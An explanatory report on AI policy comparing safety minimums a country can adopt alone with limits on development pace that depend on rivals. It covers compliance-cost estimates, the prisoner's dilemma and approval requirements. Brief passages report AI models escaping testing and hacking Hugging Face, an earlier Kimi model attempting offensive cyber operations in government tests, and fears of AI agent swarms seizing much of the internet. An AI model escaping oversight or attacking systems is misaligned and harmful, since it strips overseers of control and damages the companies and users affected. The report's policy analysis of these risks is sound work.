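# AI safety minimums a country can adopt alone and limits on pace that depend on rivals

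## Safety minimums, limits on pace, and who can adopt them alone

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. A government can by law require all such companies to meet a minimum of safety practice, or it can restrict how fast or how far the technology advances. A common view in AI policy holds that a country can adopt safety minimums alone with little disadvantage, but that limits on pace make sense only if rival countries accept them too. This view matters in late 2026 because several legislatures have passed safety minimums and the heads of some AI companies now ask for limits on pace.

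### Two kinds of rule

A safety floor, or safety minimum, is a legal requirement that every covered developer meet a minimum standard of safety practice, however fast it develops models. For example, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also sets a safety floor. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, lists its main requirements. The most advanced developers must publish a safety framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents. A company can meet both laws in full and still train its next model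 as fast as its chips allow.

A limit on pace is a rule that restricts how fast or how far AI capabilities may advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes that American law set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A pause on training is another limit on pace. Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* describes a version in which the United States and China slow the training of new models while people in both countries keep using existing ones.

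Proposals to limit pace are much vaguer than those for safety minimums. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, note that the industry has yet to agree on what "paced" development would mean. The term could refer to what models can do, how companies allocate computing power, or how they divide their resources between running current models and building new ones.

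Some rules are hard to classify as either safety minimums or limits on pace. An approval requirement, for example, forbids training, internal use or release until a model passes a safety test. It is written as a safety minimum, since it requires a safety practice and doesn't set a speed, but it works as a limit on pace if the test takes a long time or nobody yet knows how to pass it.

Binding safety minimums now exist in the European Union and in three American states. The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand access to a model, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, and request that it withdraw a model from the market (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final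 version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and according to the law firm Davis Polk, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that takes effect on the same day as New York's. The Illinois law goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

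The state laws reach only a handful of companies. According to Levi and colleagues, all three cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and use annual revenue above $500 million to identify large developers. The laws mostly require disclosure. An Illinois developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours (California allows 15 days), but it does not need anyone's permission to release the model. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

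There is less at the federal level. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so it is not a floor in the sense used here. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal that would let federal law override state AI laws for three years. Limits on pace remain proposals everywhere.

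### Leaders, followers and reciprocity

The leader is the country with the most capable models, currently the United States, and the follower is the country behind it, currently China. The raw lead is the number of months since the leader first had the capability the follower has now. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, give an example: OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a model that had mastered the same approach four months later, so the raw lead on that capability was about four months. The raw lead may differ from how long the United States could have stood still before China drew level, because DeepSeek's engineers had already seen from o1 that the approach worked and might have taken longer without that knowledge.

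Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run models. Anthropic, which has a stake because it competes with the Chinese developers, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. A rule's competitive disadvantage is the money, compute or months of lead that a country loses relative to its rivals by adopting it.

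Reciprocity is the condition that rivals accept a comparable restriction and comply with it. Compliance is harder to secure than agreement, because a rival can sign an agreement and then train a forbidden model in secret. A country that insists on reciprocity therefore also needs a way to check that rivals are complying.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms the common view comes down to four premises, the last of which is the conclusion its supporters draw from the other three:

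1. Safety floors cost the country that imposes them little.
2. A country that slows down alone gives up ground to its rivals.
3. Floors spread to other countries, and limits on pace do not.
4. Therefore limits on pace need reciprocity, and floors do not.

People who agree on little else distinguish, in some form, between safety minimums that one party can adopt alone and limits on pace that depend on rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) commits Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators at once but leaves limits on the rate of progress to coordination with others. OpenAI's leaders want an international organization that could slow frontier development by coordinated action, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that describes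 "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" on every company and every country (reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask for a slowdown now, but they asked the US government to help build the tools for one in case it becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Officials stress different parts of the argument. Vice President Vance has warned that an American pause could leave the country at the mercy of Chinese AI. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) cites reports of AI agents that hacked real companies, a danger a state can act on regardless of what China does. Safety advocates mostly accept that a country that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, though critics often accuse them of wanting America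 to stop by itself. Astral Codex Ten quotes the activist group Pause AI, which wants a treaty that China also signs, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says the goal is not for one country to cease research "and fall behind".

Each premise also has opponents. Senator Ted Cruz disputes that safety minimums put a country at little disadvantage, and has said that America will not beat China if it chooses to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that a country gives up little by slowing down, because AI knowledge leaks quickly to competitors and the contest has no finish line. Leicht and Singer allow that limits on pace could spread. Beijing dismissed the September calls to slow down, but Singer thinks its position may well change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Amodei departs from the conclusion,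 since the plan would have companies in democratic countries limit the rate of progress among themselves whether or not China agrees.

The premise that safety minimums spread has good support inside the United States. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) documents that New York's final law closely tracks California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws together as a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models nationwide. But the states share one market and one legal system, so New York's example is weak evidence for the premise as it applies to foreign governments, some of them hostile.

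### The prisoner's dilemma

The claim that slowing alone gives up ground usually rests on the prisoner's dilemma, an idea from game theory. Police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet. This is a collective action problem, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) defines as a situation where everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest.

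With two countries in place of the suspects, the outcomes look like this:

| | Country B slows | Country B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A slows** | Both gain time to make AI safer, and neither loses ground | A falls behind and B pulls ahead |
| **Country A continues** | A pulls ahead and B falls behind | Neither loses ground, and neither gains time to make AI safer |

Suppose B slows. A can also slow and share the extra time, or it can continue and take the lead. If A values the lead more, it continues. Now suppose B continues. A can slow and fall behind, or continue and hold its position, so it continues again. B reasons in the same way. Both countries therefore continue (the bottom right-hand cell), although both would prefer that they both slow (the top left). Promising to slow does not change this, because each country has the same reason to break the promise as it had to refuse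 it. Inspections and penalties might, since they make cheating less attractive.

All of this depends on how the two governments rank the four cells. A has to prefer racing ahead alone to slowing together, and a government frightened enough of its own most advanced systems would not. A also has to believe that a lead lasts. If Arbel and Tokson are right that each advance by the leader soon helps the follower, A has less to gain from continuing while B slows than the table suggests.

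Safety minimums are supposed to avoid the dilemma because a country can be better off adopting them whatever its rival does. Suppose country A requires its developers to guard their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. The rule protects A whether or not country B passes a similar one. If it also costs little, A is better off adopting it and has no reason to wait for B.

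Companies face the same payoffs as countries. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an industry in which many see a need to slow down but no single lab can risk doing so alone. The usual solution for companies in one country is a law that binds all of them at once. Leicht's requirements for pacing include such a law, with the government codifying the industry's consensus so that no company could defect. The United States and China have no government above them that could do the same.

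### Three questions that debates run together

There are three separate questions about a proposed rule: whether it is worth having, whether one country can adopt it alone, and whether it works if others do not follow. Much of the disagreement over AI policy comes from answering one of these when somebody has asked another. Astral Codex Ten satirizes this confusion. A supporter proposes that America and China negotiate a pause that both can verify, and the opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused. That reply is an objection to pausing alone, which the supporter never suggested, and it does not address whether a mutual pause would be good. Amodei separates feasibility from desirability when he calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and a reader could accept either claim and reject the other.

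The premises about cost and lost ground bear on whether a country can act alone, and the premise about spread bears on how often others will follow. None of the four premises shows whether a given rule is worth having. A safety minimum can cost little and be popular abroad but still be useless, for instance if developers publish frameworks without changing how they work.

A rule that a country can adopt alone also may not work unless other countries adopt it. For example, a duty to guard model weights and a duty to make models refuse to help with biological weapons might each burden a country very little. The first protects that country's models from theft regardless of what other governments do. The second stops people from misusing the models it covers, but a determined person can turn to a similarly capable foreign model without that safeguard, and the resulting disease could spread to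 the country that adopted the rule.

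## What safety minimums cost the country that imposes them

The first premise of the common view is that a safety minimum puts the country that imposes it at little disadvantage. A legal duty can reduce a country's lead by requiring developers to assign staff to it, use computing power for tests, write documents for regulators, and possibly hold back a finished model until this work is done.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, illustrates the staff work that safety minimums can require. *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a compliance team preparing its first report under the code. The team documents how the developer evaluated its model, under what conditions testers tried to break it, and how the developer assessed systemic risks and reports incidents. According to *How to Comply With the EU’s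 AI Act*, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. In California, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a risk assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

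Safety minimums can reduce a country's lead in three ways. Salaries and fees use money that a developer could have spent on chips. Tests use chips that could have trained the next model. Delay shortens the lead directly, but only if other work also stops.

### Estimates in money

The blogger Scott Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimates the cost of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal. All three would have the largest companies publish a safety policy, test whether their models can help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they can. The estimate has five steps:

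1. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on public models. Alexander puts their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million, and allows $25 million for a company that pays higher salaries.
2. Training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing would therefore add about a thousandth at most.
3. People who work at AI labs told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay. They suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs.
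4. The next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.
5. The United States has about ten times as much compute as China. If training costs 2% more, the same money buys a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times.

Nine-tenths of the 1% comes from the third step, which is based on informal conversations. Only the cost of the tests is based on a budget, and it is a small part of the total.

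Two estimates from 2024 cover only the cost of testing. *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (Center for AI Policy, 2024), published by an advocacy group in October, estimates that mandatory evaluations before release would cost less than 0.5% of upfront training costs. It assumes that only developers of the most powerful models would have to run them. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, published in November by the group's analyst Claudia Wilson (2024), estimates that a high-quality set of evaluations costs about $235,000. That is 0.12% of the estimated $191 million that Google spent on training Gemini, and 0.3% of the $78 million for GPT-4. Wilson calls this back-of-the-napkin math, and it leaves out the cost of delaying a release.

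Alexander's testing budget is about a hundred times Wilson's. Training costs are also more than a hundred times higher in Alexander's example, so testing's share of the cost stays near a tenth of a percent. That share would rise if testing costs grew faster than training costs.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that the strictest duties then under negotiation would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. Like the Center for AI Policy, The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so both had a reason to find low costs.

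A critic of the RAISE Act also arrived at a low figure. For *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Will Rinehart (2025) asked several leading chatbots to read the June 2025 version of the bill, which still included regular outside audits, and estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign that the law's cost is unpredictable. But even at $500 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $1.4 million, far below the $25 million that Alexander allowed. Chatbots' guesses are poor evidence of what a law costs, and these cover only labor.

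Some estimates for other kinds of AI give much higher percentages. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance with the EU AI Act could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost. That estimate dates from 2021, before the Act had any duties for general-purpose models. The paper also cites compliance costs of up to €400,000 for some types of system. That could be enough to make a small company abandon a hiring tool, but it is roughly 0.2% of what Gemini cost to train.

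All of these figures are forecasts. The first year of binding law has produced more evidence about what the rules require than about what compliance costs. New York's law is not yet in force, and the EU code contains no cost figure, only a remark that the work on systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

The limited indirect evidence suggests that the present laws add little cost. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compares American state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A developer that already tests its models and publishes a framework pays only for what the law requires beyond that. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).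 It would probably not have done so if it found the law a heavy burden, though it also had reason to look cooperative, because its models had just escaped from testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### From money to time

A lead consists of months, so percentages of training cost need converting. Alexander takes a tenfold compute advantage to be worth one to two years. Suppose that equal multiplications of compute always buy equal amounts of time, so that going from one to ten units helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. A rule that adds a fraction *c* to training costs then takes away

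*T* × log₁₀(1 + *c*)

where *T* is the time that tenfold compute is worth. For a 2% cost, the logarithm is 0.0086. Multiplied by 365 days, that gives about three days, and by 730 days, about six.

| Added training cost | Remaining compute advantage | Lead lost if tenfold compute is worth one year | Lead lost if it is worth two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.99 times | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 1% | 9.9 times | 1.6 days | 3.2 days |
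| 2% | 9.8 times | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 15 days | 30 days |

Even these numbers may be too high for the richest developers, because they are based on the assumption that every dollar spent on compliance reduces spending on compute. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. Ten years of testing at $25 million a year would equal 0.03% of those commitments. A company in that position can hire evaluators without buying fewer chips, so testing slows it down only by using some of its compute.

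Delay is different because no amount of money makes up for it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that sets up voluntary government review of new frontier models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and that the order can't be used to create a mandatory license. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that general release can be delayed by more than 30 days, because the public usually gets a model after those partners do.

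If a law required a 30-day wait before release, a developer might pay nothing for the review and still lose up to 30 days. By Alexander's conversion between cost and delay, training costs would have to rise by 10% to 21% to set the developer back as much. A percentage of training cost is therefore the wrong measure for any safety minimum that includes a wait. The developer could lose less than 30 days because the wait need not stop its research. If it can use the finished model internally and train the successor in the meantime, it loses a month of sales but perhaps very little of its technical lead.

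Developers also accept delays that no law requires. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking, and Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Six weeks is several times longer than the delay implied by any of the cost estimates for frontier models. A legally required wait adds less delay if the developer would have spent part of that time on safeguards anyway.

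### Krishnan's reply

Rohit Krishnan's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of Alexander's premises but rejects the conclusion. Krishnan's main objection is that adding up the price of evaluators and their compute gives the right answer only if safety work is separate from everything else the company does, which Krishnan thinks is true of no organization. Each new duty adds "coordination friction" because people wait for one another and the company tries fewer ideas in a month. Krishnan's example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in the legal department. Krishnan believes the strain on the business far exceeds 2.5% of output. Facebook presumably considers the strain worthwhile, since the lawyers also prevent expensive mistakes.

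Krishnan adds that compliance work may deter the brilliant 22-year-olds whom the labs want to hire. A commenter on the post who has many friends in AI research disagrees. The commenter writes that most of these friends want developers to build advanced AI with some care, and that many have moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or universities.

A second objection is that Alexander assumes China will stay a "fast follower", a country that accepts weaker models and tries to win by applying them widely in factories, drones and robots. Krishnan doubts it will. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, says he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government has often redirected huge sums once it saw a strategic opportunity. If China decided to compete for the best model, a small American slowdown would matter more.

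Krishnan then asks in which futures a given slowdown would matter. Five uncertain quantities, such as the speed of AI progress and China's time to catch up, with four possible values each, produce 1,024 possible worlds. In some of them, AI starts to improve itself, the first country to reach superintelligence wins everything, and the race is close. Every month counts in those worlds, and a rule that noticeably slows developers would be a disaster. If the United States instead has a durable advantage, being six months slower might be fine. If AI improves gradually and the winner is whoever applies it best, the question is whether the rules slow adoption. Krishnan concludes that whether safety rules would lose the race depends on the rule and the future. Krishnan also favors several of the duties that Alexander defends, including whistleblower protection and testing models before release.

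The two are closer on cost than the exchange suggests. Alexander's 1% already includes a tenfold markup for complexity, personnel and delay, which is much of what Krishnan means by friction. Friction would have to be at least ten times larger than that estimate to shorten the lead by a month. Krishnan's Facebook example doesn't show that friction is that large, because it includes no figure for the strain, and a legal department that handles every kind of law is a poor model for a few duties on testing and disclosure. But nobody has measured friction in an AI lab, so Alexander can't rule it out either. Krishnan's point about close races is harder to answer, because losing three days, though trivial with a year's lead, matters much more when the lead is a few weeks.

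### Later rules, and rules for those who apply AI

An accurate estimate of what today's laws cost can understate the eventual cost if more laws follow. Krishnan warns of a "regulatory ratchet", in which a sensible guardrail creates an apparatus that keeps growing, and cites financial regulation after 2008 and aviation security after the September 11 attacks.

American AI law has moved in this direction. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois audit duty as part of a wider shift from documenting safety practices to proving that they work. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three state laws together move American rules toward something comparable to the EU's AI Act. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors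 embedded in companies and emergency "kill switches". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) supports SB 53 and describes it as a first step that California will need to build on.

How much this matters depends on the size of each addition. Ten rules that each add 1% to training costs would together take between two weeks and a month off the lead, while ten that each add 10% would multiply training costs by 2.6 and take off five to ten months. Alexander concedes that a set of rules on the larger scale could change the outcome of a close race, but he argues that people who worry about this should first look at bigger influences on the lead, above all American chip exports to China. That is a good argument about priorities, but the rules would still shorten the lead by the same amount.

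The percentages above exclude the cost of rules for those who apply AI. Alexander treats these rules as the more serious threat to America's position. Under Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as he describes it, a school, hospital or business that uses AI to make decisions must assess every year whether the system discriminates, notify everyone affected and let them appeal. A trillion-dollar developer can easily afford a fixed cost per model, but a small business faced with these requirements may decide not to use AI at all. If China hopes to win by applying AI widely, falling behind in applying it would hurt America most.

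The available figures for such rules come mostly from opponents. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*, again used chatbots to estimate that a California bill on automated decisions would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, puts the cost of California's new privacy, cybersecurity and AI rules at nearly $16,000 a year for a small business. A less partisan source, Germany's Federal Statistical Office, estimated in 2024 that one high-risk system under the EU AI Act would cost roughly $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year after that.

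None of these rules is a safety minimum for frontier developers, and a legislature can pass one kind without the other, as California did with SB 53. The EU put both kinds in one act, though it has since delayed some of the duties. The claim that safety minimums cost little therefore holds for laws that apply only to developers. Alexander says that safety advocates want almost nothing from ordinary users of AI, except in places such as biological laboratories and missile silos. Krishnan replies that AI regulation does reach the people who apply the technology, as it already has in Colorado.

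### China's own rules

The competitive disadvantage a country takes on by imposing safety minimums also depends on what its rival's developers have to do. Opponents of regulation often leave this out. Writers at the Hoover Institution, for example, warn that overregulation would slow American growth "while others raced ahead" and could drive talent and investment abroad.

China has had binding rules for generative AI longer than any American state has had a frontier law. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. The service's output must uphold "core socialist values". Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text,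 images, audio and video.

These rules mainly serve censorship and social control, and they require little that would prevent a catastrophe. Their motive doesn't change how much they slow Chinese developers relative to foreign rivals, though, because a week of testing causes the same delay whether a chatbot is being tested for forbidden political answers or for help with weapons. The burden is limited because the Measures apply only to models offered to the public in China, so a company can train and use a model internally without going through the process. Like the American and European rules, the Chinese rules mostly slow release.

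Chinese developers also voluntarily accept some disadvantages for the sake of safety. In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, after removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, so the safety measure put Moonshot behind a domestic competitor it would otherwise have beaten on this test.

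Moonshot's sacrifice was limited, since even after the cuts the new model is far better at hacking than the older Kimi K3, which solved only 33.3% of the same tasks. The new model also came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Moonshot had reasons to act, because Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations in tests by the American and British governments (NIST). According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would push the limits of hacking ability. The article also describes draft export controls that China proposed that month, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities. These rules would restrict exports more than domestic development.

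Developers subject to American safety minimums therefore compete with rivals that are also regulated. Nobody has published comparable figures for what the two sets of rules cost, so we can't conclude that the burdens cancel out.

### Floors that may help the country that adopts them

Some supporters go further and argue that safety minimums can increase a country's lead. Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, claims that well-designed regulation often speeds up innovation because clear rules reduce uncertainty. As Abiri acknowledges, most of the research on this question concerns environmental rules, and one of the reviews he cites finds that their effects on competitiveness are generally small. This is better evidence that safety minimums do little harm to competitiveness than that they improve it.

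The case for security rules is more concrete, because a data center that a dangerous AI can't break out of is also harder for Chinese spies to break into. Alexander calls SB 53 the strictest existing AI cybersecurity law because it requires developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights. Krishnan replies that labs already guard their weights because they are worth billions of dollars, and that protecting them extends the US lead only if China's progress depends on theft, which Krishnan doubts.

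Anthropic gives theft and evasion much more weight. It argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in export controls and stopping "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Even if Anthropic is right, a duty to guard weights would achieve only part of this, because distillation requires only a model's answers, which a company can get through an ordinary account. Chips that report their location would help prevent smuggling, and Alexander points out that safety advocates want these too. But a law that requires developers to describe their security, as SB 53 does, may not make them improve it.

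Safety minimums might also help adoption by increasing trust. Autumn Dorsey (2025), in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that China can order its people to use AI while America has to persuade its own. Dorsey cites a survey in which 81% of respondents said they would trust AI more if laws governed its use. Wilson argued similarly in 2024, when 5% of American businesses used AI. By Dorsey's account, about 10% had adopted it by the end of 2025, before any state's frontier law took effect. Adoption roughly doubled without these laws, so a lack of trust in regulation can't have held it back much, and few customers are likely to choose a product because its developer files risk assessments with California.

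Alexander's last argument is that small rules now can prevent much harsher ones later. Governments overreact after disasters, and even a minor AI catastrophe could do to the industry what the September 11 attacks did to aviation. A safety minimum with a 1% cost takes two or three days off the lead. If a catastrophe would lead to a six-month shutdown, the minimum makes up for those days, on average, once it reduces the chance of a catastrophe by one or two percentage points.

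Safety minimums can spare a country a backlash only if they make accidents less likely. The events of 2026 support the claim that accidents lead to a backlash, but not the claim that minimums prevent them. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI and others called for stricter rules, and Newsom issued his order within weeks of OpenAI's request. SB 53 had been in force since January and had not prevented the hack.

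## Safety minimums that slow development or prepare for slowing it

California's SB 53 gives no official the power to hold a model back. A legislature that wants to prevent another Hugging Face hack, rather than just learn about it afterward, has to let someone outside the company refuse permission. A strong enough safety minimum therefore also limits pace, because a refusal stops the company from moving ahead.

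### Six requirements and the delay they can cause

The table lists six requirements for frontier developers, starting with the one that can delay them least. Nobody has measured these delays, so the order is based on what has to wait while a developer complies and who decides what to do about a bad result.

| Requirement | What waits | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety practices and incidents | Almost nothing | The developer reports it and decides what to do |
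| Testing of each new model | Release, while the tests run | The developer decides what to do |
| Outside audit | Usually nothing, unless the auditor rejects the evidence | The auditor reports it, and the developer decides |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing automatically, but evaluators can object during training | The evaluators can publish it, and the developer decides |
| Approval before release | Sales, until the model passes | The regulator blocks the release |
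| Approval before further training | Development itself, until the model passes | The regulator blocks the next training run |

Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a company permanently. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that evaluators at Anthropic have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and may publish findings without the company editing them. Embedded evaluators can cause more delay than auditors because they see a model during training, and because a company can't easily ignore a warning that may become public. The order of the middle rows is debatable, because an annual audit like the one in Illinois mostly reviews finished work and so may delay a model less than a test required before release.

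The biggest difference is between embedded evaluators and approval before release. If a law doesn't require approval, the developer decides how to respond to bad findings, and the law delays a model only for as long as the paperwork, tests or questions take. An approval requirement can delay a model indefinitely.

Anthropic now imposes both kinds of approval on itself. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models so that safeguards can keep up. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, the pause will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, and some launches have already slipped. This pause mostly costs Anthropic sales. The six-week delay to its next model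 is more serious because it postpones pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### When approval becomes a pause

An approval requirement costs little while models pass, and becomes a pause when they fail. Suppose that a test takes *t* weeks, that a developer needs *f* weeks to repair a model that failed, and that each attempt has a chance *p* of passing. On average the developer needs 1/*p* attempts, and it has to repair the model after every attempt except the last. The expected delay is therefore

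*t*/*p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

If a test takes two weeks and each repair takes six, the average delay is about three weeks when models pass nine times out of ten, ten weeks when they pass half the time, and 74 weeks when they pass one time in ten. The same legal text could produce any of these delays, depending on how hard it is to make a model safe enough to pass, which nobody knows when the legislature votes. The formula may also underestimate the delay, since it gives every repair the same chance of working, and if nobody knows how to fix the problem, the pause lasts until someone finds out.

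People who disagree about slowing down can therefore support the same bill, some because they expect models to meet its requirements with little burden, and others because they expect models to fail, which would pause development without a legislature voting explicitly for a pause.

The requirement also puts a country at the greatest disadvantage when tests find real danger, because its developers stop while a rival without the requirement can keep going. A government in that position will be tempted to lower the standard, which would reduce both the delay and the protection. A company that judges its own models faces the same temptation.

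In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht counts approval requirements as limits on pace and describes three types of limit. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into developing AI. Safety gates are standards that developers have to meet before they continue, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. Safety gates are both pacing and safety legislation, but Leicht warns against confusing the two, because a person can want either without the other. For example, someone who opposes every substantive safety rule might still want slower progress so that cyberdefenders and legislators can keep up.

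### From disclosure to limits on pace

Amodei's proposals moved through this whole range in just over a year. In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53 and similar laws that only required disclosure. *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that the exact form of the risks was still unclear, and that strict rules might have created pointless duties while missing the real dangers. Legislators could use the evidence from disclosure to write more targeted laws later.

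By mid-2026 Amodei thought that time had come, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how dangerous frontier models could be for cybersecurity. He proposed regulating frontier models like airplanes. Qualified outsiders would test them for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a release that presented unacceptable risks. He reserved stricter rules for systems that resemble weaponizable nuclear material, and warned against regulating beyond what the evidence supports.

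A few months later Amodei called for a slowdown. The September essay gives two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and since about the summer this had made progress drastically faster. The other reason was the Hugging Face hack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay sets out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

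1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Nolan reports that they would start with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

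Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about the risks of stronger systems. Current models show many of the relevant failures. He thinks an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five elements, which Parekh (2026) summarizes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*:

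1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government can block a release or an internal training run.
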